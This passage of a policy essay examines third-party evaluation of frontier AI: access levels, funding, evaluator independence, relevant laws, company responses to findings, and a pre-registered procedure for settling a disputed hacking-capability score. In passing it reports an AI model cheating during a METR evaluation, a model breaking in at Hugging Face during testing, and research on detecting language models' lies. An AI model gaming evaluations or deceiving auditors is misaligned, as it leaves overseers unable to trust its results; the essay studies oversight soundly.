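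Under the letter's proposal, companies could redact material only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only through a time-limited process. The proposal does not require a notice wherever material is missing, though it does call for evaluators to be open about their access and terms. Intellectual property is also broad enough to include evidence of danger. Notices like those METR can publish under its terms with Anthropic would solve part of this problem.

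The letter also calls for protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and for funding that continues when an evaluator's findings are unflattering. But a company can punish an evaluator more simply by not inviting it back, and the letter doesn't specifically address future access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access rights and legal protection before a review starts, so that a company can't cut off access when evaluators follow up a worrying result. This would protect the current review, but the company could still decline to invite the evaluators back for another.

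Funding may be the hardest condition to meet. Even METR, which takes no payment, uses companies' models for free. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. This could stop a company from paying its own examiner directly, but the Forum is the developers' industry body, so somebody else would need to decide who gets the money. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. The Health Effects Institute, which is funded by both the regulator and the industry, is an encouraging precedent.

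### How much access, and for what test

AEF-1 calls for "sufficient" access but does not define what is sufficient for a given test. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is similarly vague in calling for "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access that would make such terms more precise.

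| Level | What evaluators can do | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question the model and read its answers, with minimal information about it | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Also see some of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities behind each word, with substantial information about it | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | Examine all its inner workings and retrain it, with comprehensive information about it | A very large jump, or a release decision that depends on the result |

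Charnock and colleagues argue that more access reduces both false negatives and false positives. An evaluator who sees too little may miss a dangerous ability, and one without time to repeat a test may report an ability the model lacks. Evaluators often have little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest category of access time in the proposal is over 20 working days.

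Evaluators with more access could leak trade secrets, or use a version of the model without safeguards to plan an attack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and rooms where visitors read documents under supervision.

The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science deals with the quality of the test. It tells evaluators to define precisely what they want to measure before they start, to check automatic grading against human judgement on a representative sample, and to record any changes they make to the test, with the reasons and the effect on the results. The guide has no section on funding, conflicts of interest, redaction or retaliation, and it does not cover how to interpret results. An evaluator could follow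 all of it and still let the developer edit the report. Meeting the open letter's requests would not prevent this guide's concern, a badly designed test.

### What the law requires

Most of these terms are voluntary. Illinois has gone furthest towards compulsory audits with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that from January 2028 the law will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. A compliance audit normally checks whether a company meets its obligations, and a summary would not let readers recompute a disputed score.

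California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to Goyal and colleagues, the law defines these narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation and did not have to be reported. Bills in the US Congress would also require audits, but they are only proposals.

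The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission examine general-purpose models through their public interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, a draft rule would specify that the Commission could demand a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), inspect the systems that run it, and get any access that the company gives its own employees. This would make the regulator much better informed, but it would not by itself make any files public.

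### Criticism of the evaluators

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman questions whether the forum's members are independent enough to set these terms. Bak-Coleman traces how billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, many of them linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Those charities fund the evaluators, and people move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Under its own policy, METR considers whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman thinks most people would trust the assessment materially less if the companies were oil companies like BP and Shell.

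People involved in the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, the only reply that the posts mention. In December, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argued that the standard has serious gaps:

- The checklist asks whether evaluators work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. It does not ask about recent jobs, past consulting or job offers. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.
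- The developer under test may not control the evaluator, but the standard does not expressly rule out control by a competitor.
- Nothing in the standard stops evaluators from softening a report in the hope of being invited back.
- Donors to an evaluator can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Bak-Coleman gives examples of the first two concerns. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in November 2026 was talking to Anthropic about a job, but the checklist correctly recorded that nobody worked for both organizations. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now an assessor for OpenAI, although nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any control over it.

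These examples show weaknesses in the checklist, not biased findings. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for the job talks, so METR appears to have told readers more than the checklist required. A question about the past four years and any current job talks would easily close the gap on employment. The open letter already partly closes the gap on competitors by stating that no frontier AI company should own or govern an evaluator.

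The complaint about donors is harder to answer, because most of the obvious funders have interests of their own. Many of these donors also worry about AI risk, so some readers may suspect the evaluators of going easy on the companies, while others may suspect them of exaggerating the danger. Evaluators could reduce some of this suspicion by publishing their donors' known stakes in AI companies. Companies could also help by using several evaluators with different viewpoints, as the forum demands, but only if some of those evaluators came from outside this network.

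### Whether access produces evidence, and evidence produces action

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make sure outside evaluators produce useful results now that companies have promised them access. Access lets evaluators investigate, but they still need a test that can answer their question.

Experiments by Goyal and colleagues support this distinction. They trained small neural networks to do three auditing jobs, and varied the auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of a model's inner workings it could see. Extra queries and a larger auditor helped more than seeing further into the model when the job was to measure whether it treated two groups differently. Seeing further into the model was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the answer to one question as the answer to another. When the job was to detect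 lies by four language models, most of the benefit came from the first layer of inner workings the auditor could see, and seeing more did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie.

The models in the first two experiments were tiny, so the exact trade-offs will not carry over to the largest AI systems. But the results suggest that evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they negotiate access. If a company refuses to give access to a model's internals, evaluators may be able to accept more queries instead, unless they need to check whether the company is deceiving them.

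Companies and governments may also fail to act on good evidence. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published at Harvard in November 2026, examined 449 outside reports from March 2023 to August 2026. The researchers identified 179 findings that met their criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no public record of a specific and proportionate response by the company. Governments took up 40 of a wider group of 211 safety findings in some way, but only one case led to binding action.

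The 86% figure probably overstates how often companies did nothing. The study counted a response only if the company publicly described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, and linked it to the finding, so a company that quietly fixed a problem would count as unresponsive. Stephen Casper, the study's first author, also signed the open letter and helped write the proposal for access levels, so he isn't neutral about outside evaluation. Still, if a company did act on a finding, the public usually had no way to know.

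### A procedure for one disputed claim

The proposals above mostly set terms for a whole review, but the two sides in a particular dispute could combine parts of them with lessons from other sciences. Suppose a developer's new model completes only 12% of a set of simulated break-ins, and the developer concludes that the model cannot reliably break into company networks by itself. A group of security researchers thinks the developer used a poor harness and that the model could do much better.

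**Both sides write down in advance what would change their minds.** They agree on a new test with 100 tasks and five attempts at each. They also agree that a score above 40% would count strongly against the developer's claim, a score below 20% would count for it, and anything in between would leave the matter open. The gap has to be wide because, with 100 tasks, the margin of error could be up to about nine percentage points if attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If the measured score were 30%, the true score could then be anywhere from 21% to 39%.

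Each side also states how likely it thinks a given score would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Suppose the critics think there is a 20% chance that the claim is true. They think a score below 20% is 90% likely if the claim is true, but still 60% likely if it is false, because a poor harness could hold back a capable model. By Bayes' rule, a low score would multiply their odds by 90/60, or 1.5, and raise their probability that the claim is true only from 20% to 27%. The test would do little to persuade them, and both sides would know that before anyone paid for it.

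The solution in this case is to let the critics help build the harness. If that reduces the 60% to 10%, the same low score multiplies their odds by nine and raises their probability to 69%.

This step is meant to stop people from inventing new conditions after they see the result, as Anthony Watts did with Berkeley Earth. There is little evidence that it works. Watts had made a public promise and still rejected the result, and even one of the best questions from the eight-week exchange about AI risk would have barely narrowed a typical gap. People can calculate in advance whether a test would be useless, but only if they state their probabilities honestly.

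**The parties fix the analysis before the test.** They publish the harness version, the scoring formula and the rules for crashes and cheating. Otherwise, each side can pick the rule that suits it, and the choice can make a large difference, as it did when METR had to decide how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. The critics can try prompts and settings on practice tasks until an agreed date, keeping the kind of record that the international network recommends.

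Of the proposed conditions, registering the analysis plan in advance has the best evidence behind it. The many-analyst studies show how much results can vary when teams make their own choices. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of those published before 2000, 17 out of 30 reported a significant benefit. After that year, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 out of 25 did. Other things also changed over those decades, so registration may not explain the whole drop. The PACE researchers published a protocol but later departed from it, so any change to the plan should appear next to the result, with the date and the reason.

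**There should be two reviewers.** Each side can reject candidates. The reviewers should not share a major donor, and neither should have worked for the developer or its competitors in the past four years. Both run the agreed analysis, which should catch plain mistakes. Each then adds one analysis of their own choice, labeled as an addition.

A second reviewer guards against treating one person's judgement as the only reasonable reading of the data. The two reviews of Medtronic's bone protein support this, but a single case can't show that two reviewers settle more disputes than one. The rule about donors rests only on reasoning from the kind of ties that Bak-Coleman describes.

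The reviewers should run the model themselves and keep the tasks hidden from the developer. This may be becoming practical. MINT Research describes a pilot in which, according to staff at Google DeepMind, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

**The parties should agree on what to release before anyone knows the result.** In this example, everyone gets the per-run data, the analysis code and the reviewers' reports. The transcripts could help attackers, so only approved readers see them, and the critics can nominate some of those readers. The reviewers also publish the total number of runs and a notice for each redaction.

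If the parties waited until later to agree on what to release, a developer with a bad result could give new reasons for secrecy. There is good evidence that releasing this material exposes errors, because outsiders used similar files to find the faults in SWE-bench and in Sakana's kernels. The evidence that it increases trust is weaker. It is reasonable to think that agreeing early prevents selective release, but none of the cases here tested that directly.

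**The developer's reply should be published.** The developer has, say, 60 days to accept or dispute each finding and state what it has changed. If the score is low, the critics must also publish a reply. Replies should appear alongside the reports, as the original authors' comments did in the air pollution reanalysis, and neither side can use a reply to delay publication.

This step addresses the silence that the Belfer Center found. None of the open letter's five conditions requires a company to answer what evaluators report. The Belfer researchers recommend formal rules for response and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as drugs and transport. Their data show that the problem is common, but not that requiring a reply would improve safeguards. A company could answer every finding and change nothing, so the reviewers should check any fix it claims to have made.

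**The release should include a log of corrections.** Each entry should record the date, the old and new figures, the cause, who found the mistake, and whether the correction moves the score across 20% or 40%. A change from 43% to 38% would matter much more here than one from 60% to 55%, because it crosses 40%. Without a log, a corrected figure can simply replace the old one, as in the technical report on IQuest-Coder, and people who cited the earlier score may never hear about it.

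That case and the repeated corrections to FrontierMath show why a log is useful. The log's effect on trust is uncertain because the experiments on admitting failures and drawbacks gave mixed results, so an evaluator that logs its mistakes may look worse at first than one that hides them.
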